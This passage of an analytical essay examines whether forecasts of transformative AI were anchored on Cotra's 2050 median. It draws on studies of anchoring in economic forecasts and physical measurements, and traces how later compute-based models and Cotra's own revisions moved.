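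Known outcomes make it possible to detect this without knowing what the forecasters would have said on their own. Suppose last month's figure was 100 and all the evidence, including last month's figure, supports 200 for this month. A forecaster who gives last month's figure an extra weight of 0.2 will say 180. If the forecast is otherwise sound, the outcome will on average be 200, which is 20 higher. In general,

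average error = w / (1 − w) × (F − A)

where the error is the outcome minus the forecast. With w = 0.2, forecasts miss by a quarter of the distance they have already moved from the old figure, and in the same direction. An economist with a long series of forecasts and outcomes can look for this pattern and estimate w from it.

Investors seem to have corrected for the bias. Campbell and Sharpe found that bond yields responded only to the part of each forecast error that anchoring could not have predicted. Readers of AI forecasts have no series of past outcomes to learn such a correction from. If forecasts of TAI are biased towards 2050, nobody can measure the bias this way until TAI arrives, and even then there will be only one outcome.

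In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed another test, which can be run before the outcome is known. It checks whether one revision to a forecast of a fixed event helps to predict the next. He found that revisions often continued in the same direction, which shouldn't happen if forecasters use new information fully as it arrives. Researchers could apply this test to AI forecasts now, but those forecasts all concern much the same event, so they would provide less independent evidence than economic forecasts, which cover many different quarters and years.

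*Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) developed a related test that compares the revision in the average forecast with the error that remains. If the average forecast of inflation rises from 2% to 3% and inflation turns out to be 4%, the forecast moved only halfway to the correct value. If this happens regularly, the errors are predictable from the revisions. The paper found widespread evidence of this pattern among professional forecasters and other groups, in the United States and elsewhere.

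*Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) found that the consensus forecast reacts too little to news, which looks like anchoring, but that individual forecasters typically react too much to their own news. Both can be true because forecasters see different information, and much of what each one sees is noise.

Suppose four forecasters all expect inflation of 2%. Each then receives evidence that the others don't see, pointing to 2%, 3%, 5% and 6% respectively. Inflation will be 4%, the average of those four values. Suppose also that, over many past cases, inflation ended up only 0.3 of the way from the old forecast to the value one person's evidence suggested. Each forecaster should then give their evidence a weight of 0.3, but these forecasters overreact and give it 0.5.

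| Value suggested by a forecaster's evidence | Forecast with a weight of 0.5 | Forecast with the correct weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3% | 2.5% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 6% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Average: 4% | 3.0% | 2.6% |

The forecaster whose evidence pointed to 6% was lucky this time. Over many such cases inflation would average 3.2%, so a forecast of 4% would be too high on average. Yet the average of the four forecasts rises only to 3%, a point too low. Averaging the forecasts cancels most of the noise, so the group's combined evidence deserves far more weight than any member should give to their own. If everyone gave their own evidence the correct weight, the average forecast would be even further below actual inflation.

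A survey median or community prediction can therefore move too slowly even when no individual forecaster is anchored. This could explain some of what Campbell and Sharpe found, since they studied consensus forecasts. The effect is probably smaller for AI, where forecasters mostly read about the same new models and the same trends in computation, so there is less private noise for averaging to cancel.

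There is also evidence that economic forecasters follow one another. In surveys on inflation, unemployment, interest rates and growth, respondents tend to revise their forecasts towards the typical answer in the previous survey, even after allowing for the economic data available at the time. Among results on economic forecasts, this is the closest to a later AI forecaster moving towards a published median. Some of the respondents' revisions may be sensible deference, because the previous survey contains information that no single respondent has. But they take in new information more slowly than they should, even though they regularly learn the results.

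### Measurements of physical constants

In a 1986 study of physical constants such as the speed of light, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared older published values with later, much more accurate ones. They divided each difference by the standard error that the original physicists had reported. If those standard errors had been right, only about one difference in twenty should have been more than twice the standard error. Differences that large were much more common, and successive measurements tended to cluster around earlier published values.

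In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. Several measurements from the previous decade were within a few kilometres per second of this. The modern value is about 299,792, so Birge was wrong by about four times his stated error, and the agreement among the measurements was misleading.

One explanation is that physicists look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value, and stop looking once it agrees. Someone adjusting the inputs to a model of AI timelines could do the same, checking the assumptions carefully if the answer is 2030 and publishing if it is 2048. But physicists who used similar instruments or corrections could also have made the same errors without being influenced by earlier results. The historical record alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

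Of the records from other fields, this one is closest to AI timelines in the feedback people get. The physicists were experts who cared about accuracy, and they worked for years without knowing the right answer. But they had instruments that gave a new reading each time, whereas an AI forecaster has to judge how much computation TAI will need. The study is therefore a reason to distrust narrow ranges around a popular date, though it doesn't estimate how many years anchoring might add.

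### Small revisions can be a sign of skill

Good forecasters tend to make small revisions, so slow movement away from an old forecast is weaker evidence of anchoring than it would be if they made large ones. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions, such as whether a particular president would leave office by a certain date. They measured how often people changed their forecasts, how large the changes were, and how often people entered the same number again. Somebody who said 25%, confirmed it, moved to 45% and then dropped to 9% had made two changes averaging 28 percentage points.

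The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their predictions. Less skilled ones tended to confirm their first answer or make infrequent, large changes. None of the forecasters in this analysis could see other people's predictions, so the small changes were not attempts to stay close to the crowd.

As the researchers explained in Scientific American, they also randomly assigned about half of the participants to an hour of forecasting training. The trained group then updated their forecasts more often and by smaller amounts than the untrained group, and their forecasts were more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues concluded that the smaller updates accounted for part of the improvement.

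Small steps away from 2050 are therefore weak evidence of partial adjustment. Repeating 2050 for years despite new evidence would be more suspicious, since forecasters in the tournament who confirmed their old answers tended to be inaccurate.

However, people who made small changes did better because their initial forecasts were better and needed little correction. Someone who starts twenty years too late and moves two years at a time will be wrong for a long while. In the tournament, participants saw their scores and rankings throughout the season and could learn whether their first guesses were usually good. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. Forecasts of TAI have the same problem, and nobody in 2020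 had a record of successful TAI forecasts to show that 2050 was a good starting point.

### How example odds changed estimates of extinction

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect of context in a survey about human extinction. Its research director described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The 5% figure fell between the 6% given by experts in the institute's 2022 tournament and the 1% given by "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.

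The researchers then asked members of the same group again, this time showing them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents completed the phrase "1 in X" instead of giving a percentage. The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the original medians.

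Some of this looks like anchoring. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a follow-up, several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret those answers, because the respondents might only have meant that the risk was very low. The second survey added examples, but it also asked for odds instead of percentages. People rarely use percentages for one-in-a-million events, so this change may have lowered the estimates by itself. To separate the effects, the researchers could show one group the same rare events as percentages, and ask another group for odds after showing them only common events.

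Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure he gave of around 1 in 50,000. Her change could be judged against a known answer, but nobody can check in the same way whether 5% or 1 in 15 million is the better estimate of extinction risk, or yet check a median date for TAI.

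The survey shows that people without settled views can give very different answers depending on the numbers presented with the question. The effect on AI dates is unlikely to be as large, because most people have a much better sense of the difference between ten years and thirty than of the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million. Professional forecasters may also be less susceptible than the public, but the institute had not yet tested experts or superforecasters when Karger gave the interview.

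People with firm views can be very hard to persuade. In the institute's tournament, specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing their forecasts, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views. A later project involved 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. The two groups converged very little after perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question.

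These results suggest that an earlier number influences people most when they have not yet formed a view. Someone who first thought seriously about AI timelines in 2021, when Cotra's median was already circulating, was probably more susceptible to anchoring on it than someone who had held a different date for years. The person with the long-held date might still be anchored on their own old forecast.

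### How to test the effect of an earlier AI date

None of the experiments above showed people an earlier forecast for TAI or AGI. The most useful model for designing one that does is an experiment by Roth and Wohlfart (2020), who showed members of a representative online panel in the United States different professional forecasts of the chance of a recession. People changed their expectations for the economy in response to the forecast they saw, and adjusted their plans for spending and buying shares. But professional forecasts are informative, so these changes were not necessarily anchoring.

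An experiment on AI dates would need to separate trust from anchoring. Researchers could define TAI for everyone in the same way, then randomly show some people a real forecast with a median of 2050 and others a real forecast with a median of 2035. A third group would see no date. Two more groups would see the same years, but would first watch a computer pick them at random. If the average answers after seeing 2050 and 2035 were 2043 and 2037, the weight on the date would be

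w = (2043 − 2037) / (2050 − 2035) = 0.4

Part of that 0.4 could be justified in the groups with real forecasts, but all of it would be anchoring in the groups with random years, provided the participants believed the years were random. The researchers should check this, because in one study that used social security numbers, about a third of participants said they thought the numbers were informative. The dice experiments suggest that the weight in the random groups might be close to zero, which would not rule out a bias that affects only credible numbers.

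To detect that kind of bias, the researchers could add questions that resolve within a year, such as the best AI system's score on a particular test. They would also show participants earlier forecasts of those scores, then use the outcomes to calculate how much weight the earlier forecasts had deserved. People who gave them too much weight on the short questions might do the same when forecasting a date for TAI, although the best weight for a one-year forecast could be quite different from the best weight for a thirty-year one.

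Participants should give probabilities for fixed years as well as medians. Some should answer before they see any date, which would reveal their independent impression. Others should not, because giving a first answer may itself make people reluctant to change it. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

If people's medians have a standard deviation of 15 years, the experiment would need about 390 people in each of two groups to detect a three-year difference between the groups with 80% reliability. It is easy to recruit that many members of the public, but difficult to recruit that many people who forecast AI seriously, and most of those have already seen the well-known dates. An experiment now could measure how much a new number influences forecasters, but it could not show what they would have said in 2021 if they had never heard of 2050.

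## Later models that reused the report's method

Borrowing is easier to trace in a model than in a forecast that gives only a date, because a model's inputs are written down and anyone can check which ones came from Cotra's 2020 report. Several later models kept her basic calculation, which estimates the year when the largest affordable training run will reach the computation needed for transformative AI. They changed different parts of it and produced dates between about 2030 and 2043.

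Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, changed Cotra's method the least. He had written the review that urged everyone to start from her model and alter the inputs they disagreed with. He kept her equation, went through her spreadsheet one value at a time, and remembers ending up with a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers. He mainly disagreed about how much computation TAI would need with 2020 methods, which he put well below Cotra's figure, and he suspected that the requirement would also fall faster than she projected.

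### Davidson's model of AI speeding up AI research

In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improve along fixed trends, however capable AI becomes. Tom Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, let AI contribute to that progress before it could do everything. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is a harder target than Cotra's TAI. He measured progress in *effective compute*, the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms:

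effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

With Davidson's preferred settings, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks once effective compute reaches 10³² FLOP, measured in 2020 methods, and all of them at 10³⁶. At each step the model calculates effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do at that level, then adds the AI labour to research on chips and algorithms and to the wider economy. The factors that determine effective compute then grow faster in the next step. If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half and do twice as much of each. Output rises between twofold and eightfold, depending on how much the remaining human tasks limit it.

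Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varied inputs. The median date for AGI was 2043, compared with 2053 for Cotra's model. He estimated that help from AI systems short of AGI brought the date forward by about six years, and that faster growth in spending brought it forward by about two.

He took the training requirement from Cotra almost unchanged. He multiplied it by ten, because AGI is harder than TAI, and cut the chance of needing more computation than evolution used from 10% to 4%. Using Cotra's requirement mattered about as much as everything he added. When he ran the model with a requirement centred on 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the median fell to about 2034. Someone who accepted his account of AI speeding up research, but not Cotra's comparisons with biology, could have published a date nearly ten years earlier.

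Davidson recalculated the date instead of adjusting Cotra's intuitively, so 2043 is poor evidence of anchoring on 2053. But both forecasts used the same requirement, and any mistake in it would affect both, which is good evidence that they were not independent.

### GATE

*GATE* (2025), a model from Epoch AI, combines the same approach with a fuller account of the economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research. AI gradually takes over tasks as effective compute grows, and the resulting economic growth funds more investment in AI.

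The paper takes "a rough central estimate" of 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP from Cotra for the computation needed to automate every task, and it bases the range around this figure, 10³³ to 10⁴¹, on her distribution. The model also needs a limit on how far algorithms can improve. One argument the paper considers for that limit compares the 10²⁴ FLOP that Cotra attributed to a human brain growing up with the 10³⁶ that Davidson thought AGI would take.

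Cotra's requirement assumes the methods of 2020, whereas *GATE* counts effective compute from the start of 2025, so the units do not quite match. *GATE* estimates that past algorithmic progress was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which means five years of better methods should have cut the requirement about a hundredfold. The paper's explanation of the figure doesn't mention this reduction. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, leaving the reduction out makes the forecast date two years later.

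*GATE* puts AGI in 2034 with its median settings, but that year deserves little weight as a forecast. Epoch AI recommends against reading the results as predictions, giving the example that with the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to developing AI.

### The AI Futures Model replaces the brain

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released the AI Futures Model in December 2025. Their post, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), traces the model back through *GATE*, Davidson and Cotra to earlier forecasters who compared computers with the brain. One was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1999 moved his forecast from 2010 to 2040. Another was Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who in about 2000 forecast the late 2020s.

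The new model kept effective compute but dropped the comparison with the brain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. AI Futures extended the trend in these "time horizons" to the length it thought an *automated coder* would need, and used that point to set the effective compute required. An automated coder is AI that could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. In the model's second stage, AI learns to choose research directions and experiments as well as the best human researcher. In the third, it improves itself without human help.

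The model's median date for an automated coder was late 2030 with co-author Eli Lifland's settings and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Both then moved their personal forecasts later to allow for what the model might be missing. An automated coder could arrive well before TAI, so these dates are not direct replacements for 2050.

In 2026 the group added two other ways to estimate what an automated coder needs. One extrapolates the relationship between AI capabilities and the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo thought uplift was about 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

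| Model | Computation needed | Progress in algorithms | Main addition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Six comparisons with biology | Doubling every 2–3.5 years, depending on the estimate | None | TAI about 2050 |
| Kokotajlo's version | Cotra's framework, lower values | His own values | None | About 2030 |
| Davidson, 2023 | Cotra's distribution, raised tenfold | Doubling every 2.5 years at first | AI speeds up research | AGI 2043 |
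| *GATE*, 2025 | Cotra's central estimate and range | Newer measurements | A full model of the economy | AGI 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Trend in METR's time horizons | The authors' own projection | Coding and research skill modelled separately | Automated coder 2029–2030 |

The last of these models uses none of Cotra's estimates for the training requirement, so an error in her comparison with the brain could not affect its forecast date. The date could still be wrong if progress can't be measured as effective compute.

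### A growth rate based on image recognition

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* asks why a model whose main assumptions had held up gave a date that now looks twenty years too late. Most of his answer comes from John Crox, who in 2025 checked Davidson's inputs against Epoch AI's data for the years since 2020. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. They had been close on spending and the price of computation, but had ignored that training runs were getting longer. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which had tripled each year instead of growing by the 30% they had assumed.

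Alexander describes the gap to AGI as about twelve powers of ten. At a constant rate of growth, the time needed to cross it is

years = 12 / log₁₀(growth per year)

That gives 21.6 years at 3.6-fold growth and 11.7 years at 10.7-fold. Counting from 2020, these periods end in about 2042 and 2032.

The gap can also show how much each error contributed. If algorithms improved by 30% a year, the old total of 3.6 implies that physical computation would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures put that growth at 3.6-fold, and the match with the old total is a coincidence.

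| Growth in physical computation | Growth in efficiency of algorithms | Effective compute per year | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8, as assumed | 1.3, as assumed | 3.6 | 21.6 |
| 2.8, as assumed | 1.7, the published rate for image recognition | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| 2.8, as assumed | 3.0, as measured later | 8.3 | 13.1 |
| 3.6, as measured later | 3.0, as measured later | 10.7 | 11.7 |

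Correcting the algorithms alone removes 8.5 of the 9.9 years, which supports Alexander's claim that this one input did most of the damage.

In her full model, Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025, and again once spending reached its ceiling, which is why she got a date in the 2050s rather than 2042. She also limited how much algorithms could ever improve. For the medium-horizon estimate, which had the most weight, the limit was a factor of about 1,000. Algorithms improving threefold a year would reach that limit in a little over six years, so correcting only the rate in her spreadsheet would have made algorithmic progress stop in 2026.

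Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model. Her chief source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained six image-recognition systems and measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. They found that the amount had halved about every 16 months. The only other systematic study she knew of was Katja Grace's from 2013, and she relied on a colleague's summary of it rather than examining it in detail.

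She then used these halving times as "anchoring points" and lengthened them to between two and three and a half years, depending on the estimate. She had sensible reasons for this. Researchers could work directly on a well-defined image test but not on reducing the compute a transformative model would need, and such a model might require progress on several separate problems at once. The adjustment was in the wrong direction, but the table shows that even the published rate would have left 18 years to go. Later research found that the measured speed of progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one.

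### Which models carried the error forward

Davidson's model followed Cotra's in assuming that algorithms for AGI would double in efficiency every 2.5 years. He called this conservative and noted that most measurements in particular fields showed a doubling every one to two years. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. His median still differed from Cotra's by ten years.

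That could be anchoring, since he gave her figure more weight than the measurements he cited. He may also have been convinced by her argument about narrow tests, and so relied on her reasoning and not just her number. His report supports the second explanation a little better, because in it he openly states the disagreement with the measurements and explains what difference it makes.

By 2025 better evidence was available, and *GATE* used two newer studies, one of language models and one of computer vision, that both found efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year (0.4 powers of ten). Epoch AI has since said that models become three times cheaper to develop each year through new training techniques and better data. *GATE* replaced Cotra's weakest input, the rate of efficiency growth, but kept her training requirement, whereas the AI Futures Model replaced both.

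Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox puts in Epoch AI's numbers. Crox also changed the training requirement, though Alexander's account suggests that only the growth rates changed. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, then used Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation to calculate that full automation would take 2 × 10³² FLOP, about 5,000 times less than Davidson's 10³⁶.

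Crox started from 2040, the date Davidson's model gave with its preferred settings. The faster growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, the lower requirement alone moved it to 2032, and the two together moved it to late 2028. After Crox allowed for a slowdown in growth and considered faster and slower scenarios, the average was about 2030. The requirement Davidson inherited from Cotra was therefore at least as important to Davidson's late date as the growth rates, though Crox's 2.5% is a rough judgement and he thought anything from 1% to 10% was reasonable.

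Alexander is less concerned about the requirement. He points out that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, and that using only the medium-horizon estimate barely changes the result. Her average was therefore close to her middle estimate, but that estimate could still be wrong, and Crox's figure is more than a hundred times lower.

Cotra's model also used single values for the trends in prices and algorithms, though both were uncertain. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised this two years after her report and guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she expected. Alexander says her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median. Using a range of growth rates might not have moved her 2050 median much, but it would have raised that chance. Davidson did vary his growth rates, and his model gave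 a 10% chance of AGI before 2030.

### Whether the method can give any date

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky accused Cotra's team of having enough adjustable assumptions to reach a figure they already found natural. He later made the same argument to Kokotajlo in an online discussion, asking why, if biological anchoring could produce 2030 as easily as 2050, forecasters shouldn't admit that they start with an intuition and then look for inputs to match it.

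Kokotajlo replied that he thought working with the model had shifted his intuitions, rather than the other way round, though he granted that it was hard to be sure. He agreed that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, and said he had come to accept this as part of the work. Using a model helped him state and refine his intuitions, and sometimes changed them, but they remained central.

He offered only his memory as evidence for the order of events. A note of his median written before he opened the spreadsheet would have been stronger evidence. But if he is right, the spreadsheet led at least one reader to move away from its headline date, whereas anchoring would have moved him toward it.

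Yudkowsky is clearly right that the choice of inputs can change the result a lot. Cotra's spreadsheet gave 2030 with Kokotajlo's inputs, about 2065 with Alexander's, and 2090 with her own conservative settings. Models based on measurements of AI instead of the brain still have this problem. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and changing one of them can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the last. METR's alternative has eight parameters, which gives modelers fewer ways to steer the result toward an answer they prefer.

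In 2026, the AI Futures authors tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their inputs, although Lifland had seen the results of a simple version of the uplift model before he set his. Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him nearly the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. The three methods use different data, but he chose the inputs to all of them, and the authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three people had each built one model without comparing answers.

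A method that can produce many dates can still be useful because it shows where two people disagree. Kokotajlo and Cotra could trace most of the twenty-year gap between their forecasts to the training requirement, which later evidence could then bear on. A forecaster who gives only a date, such as 2050, offers critics no assumptions to correct. Yudkowsky would object that multiplying a number nobody knows how to estimate by other numbers does not make it evidence.

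He also objected that computation was the wrong thing to measure. He expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, and compared this to the aeroplane, which nobody in 1900 could have built by spending more on existing methods. He inferred that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought, because either current methods would succeed quickly or people would find better ones before the 2050s. Alexander judges that the conclusion was right but that no such new approach had appeared by early 2026, since progress had mostly followed computation and measurable gains in efficiency.

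Critics of Alexander's retrospective disagreed about one possible exception. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting models use more computation for each answer. One critic thought this was the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant, since GPT-5 had used much less training computation than the pattern of earlier GPT models suggested. Another replied that the extra computation soon costs more than hiring people, so the gain is small compared with the many powers of ten that come from larger training runs. Davidson had allowed for this trade-off between training computation and computation per answer in 2023, and it moved his best-guess date about five years earlier, so a forecasting model based on computation could account for it.

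### Whether 2050 was itself fitted to respectable opinion

One commenter on the retrospective suggested that social pressure had more or less settled Cotra's answer in advance. The commenter argued that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, some other input would have changed to keep the date respectable. The commenter was accusing her of ordinary motivated thinking, not deceit. If Cotra did choose her inputs, even unconsciously, so that the answer would sound reasonable, later forecasters who trusted her date were partly trusting what people considered reasonable in 2020.

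Alexander replied that looking into the details had made him believe this less. He said that Cotra had little freedom over the input that turned out to be wrong, because the study she used was really the only one of its kind, and that her other inputs were more or less correct. He added that even if she had rounded the published rate in the other direction, her date would still have been far too late.

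The commenter was not persuaded, and pointed to Cotra's 2022 revision, in which she listed about five changes that brought her date forward. None was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date in 2020. Kokotajlo's date of 2030, which he got from the same spreadsheet, supports this. It shows that Cotra had room to choose, but not that she chose with the answer in mind.

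Alexander also noted that the smaller errors all pushed the date in the same direction as the large one. Fitting the answer to opinion would produce that pattern, but so would bad luck, since three independent errors all fall in the same direction one time in four.

It is also unclear which opinion Cotra would have been fitting her forecast to. A participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky recalled that many effective altruists at the time expected AI even later than 2050, and that the report had argued against putting much probability beyond 2100. Another critic argued that nobody had to adjust anything, because an institution can give the job to someone who will sincerely reach a conclusion that doesn't shock it. That would leave no trace in the spreadsheet, whereas fitting by Cotra herself might have left one. Earlier drafts showing the order in which she set the inputs, and the forecast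 date each draft gave, would be better evidence than anything either side has produced.

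## How individual forecasters revised their dates

Some forecasters have published dates repeatedly, so we can check whether their earlier dates slowed their revisions. A run of revisions that anyone with the same evidence could have predicted would suggest anchoring. Several of these forecasters, including Cotra herself, started with a date at or near 2050.

### Cotra's new dates in 2022

When Cotra released her report, its probabilities were close to her personal ones, which she said varied a good deal from day to day. Two years later she posted new probabilities for transformative AI of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. She also gave the years when her old and new forecasts passed 10% and 60%, which shows how far the early and late parts of her forecast had moved.

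| Chance that TAI has arrived | Year in her 2020 forecast | Year in her 2022 forecast | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If such a model made the field progress ten times faster, a scientist-AI that was ten years away would arrive in one. The narrower system should also need less computation to train. One reader objected that AI research often depends more on computation for experiments than on human labour, so automating the labour might speed it up much less.

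She had also changed her mind about long training horizons. She still hadn't seen much evidence that anyone could cheaply train a model to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, but she now thought the first transformative systems could work without that ability. She gave explicit weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain would be enough. She also allowed for AI revenue and AI labour speeding up research, an effect Davidson was then modelling.

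She also cited new evidence that deep learning had kept improving with scale and that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. Finally, she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten.

Cotra listed these reasons roughly in order of importance, and the news about AI came fifth and sixth out of seven. Most of her revision came from rethinking questions that were already open in 2020. Kokotajlo had reached a much earlier date in 2020, so the evidence then did not rule one out. But Cotra was not necessarily anchored just because she found an argument convincing two years late, and she credited several people with persuading her, including Kokotajlo and the researchers Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano. The lower bar also means that her 2050 and 2040 dates are for slightly different systems,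 even though she defined TAI by the same effect on the world.

### Why her figure for 2050 moved so little

Cotra measured the change in her forecast for 2036 with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the new evidence is if TAI arrives by a given year with how probable it is otherwise. It equals the new odds divided by the old odds:

- for 2036, (0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) = 3.05
- for 2050, (0.60 / 0.40) ÷ (0.50 / 0.50) = 1.5

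Readers noticed that this gave her new forecast an odd shape. The probability rises by 3.75 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year between 2040 and 2050. Someone who accepted these numbers and reached 2040 without TAI would give it a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade. One reader, whose own median was slightly earlier than Cotra's, expected to give it a much higher chance in that situation.

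Cotra said that her numbers would probably shift if she reflected more, but she defended the general shape of her probability curve. She argued that spending on large training runs was rising quickly from a low base, so each year of the boom brought a real chance of TAI. If the boom failed to produce TAI, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars by the 2040s or 2050s and would struggle to keep increasing that amount, so the yearly chance would fall. The reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but replied that Cotra would have to be fairly sure it would slow right around 2040, because uncertainty about the timing would make the curve smoother.

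Anchoring on 2050 could also explain the shape, since the probability for that well-known date changed less than the probabilities for nearer dates. However, Cotra's 2020 forecast had a similar bend at its median, rising by 35 points in the 14 years before it and by only 10 points in the 14 years after. By 2022 the bend had moved with the median to 2040.

Her new estimate of a 60% chance of TAI by 2050 is also close to what a simple calculation gives. In 2020 she put an 85% chance on TAI arriving after 2036 or never, and 50% on after 2050 or never. If she reduced the 85% to 65% and left the relative chances of all later dates alone, the 50% would become 50% × 65/85, or 38%. That implies a 62% chance of TAI by 2050.

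This calculation assumes that everything she had learned affected only the chance of an early arrival, but cheaper computation helps in every year. In her original model, a tenfold increase in the computation a developer can afford makes dates near the median about four years earlier. The probability was rising by one or two percentage points a year around then, so the price correction alone should have added four to eight points to the figure for 2050. That leaves two to six points for everything else, including the lower bar that she ranked first. She also had some reasons to expect TAI later, such as her surprise that language models hadn't found more commercial uses. Even so, 60% looks a little low given all of her views, which is a mild sign that she adjusted only partially.

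Cotra suspected that she was revising her forecast too slowly. She wrote that she faced "sluggish updating incentives", because a bigger change would make people think worse of her earlier judgement, and she might gain more credit by holding out some hope that her original view was right. If so, she was anchored on her own earlier number, and the pressure to stay near it came from having published it.

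She also described pressure toward earlier dates. Most of her social circle had emotionally accepted short timelines, which helped many of them justify a career spent on AI risk. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early, even though most economists and machine-learning researchers would have called them too early. She also spent most of her time picturing worlds in which AI moved fast. She didn't say which pressure was stronger, and there is no way to tell from her numbers.

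Another reader commented that Cotra, users of Metaculus and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, used very different arguments about timelines but tended to give similar median years. This reader found all the arguments weak and thought everyone could easily be wrong.

### Cotra's later figures

In November 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, took part in a written discussion called *AI Timelines*. They each estimated how long it would be before AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Cotra's median was 13 years (about 2036), Kokotajlo's was 4 (about 2027) and Erdil's was 40 (about 2063). All three had spent hundreds of hours on the subject and knew Cotra's report, but none of their medians was within a decade of 2050.

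Cotra later gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone considerably easier than TAI. Her 2020 model had put the chance of affording TAI at about 5% by 2028 and 9–11% by 2031 or 2032. She said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and to engineers there and at METR, because they understood the arguments she cared about as well as she did and had much more practical experience with the latest systems. Agreement between her later dates and theirs therefore provided little independent confirmation.

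In January 2026 she published forecasts for the year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than a quarter. She gave a 5% chance to AI that could beat the world's best expert in any field. She also scored her forecasts for 2025. She had overestimated AI on nearly every benchmark and badly underestimated AI revenue.

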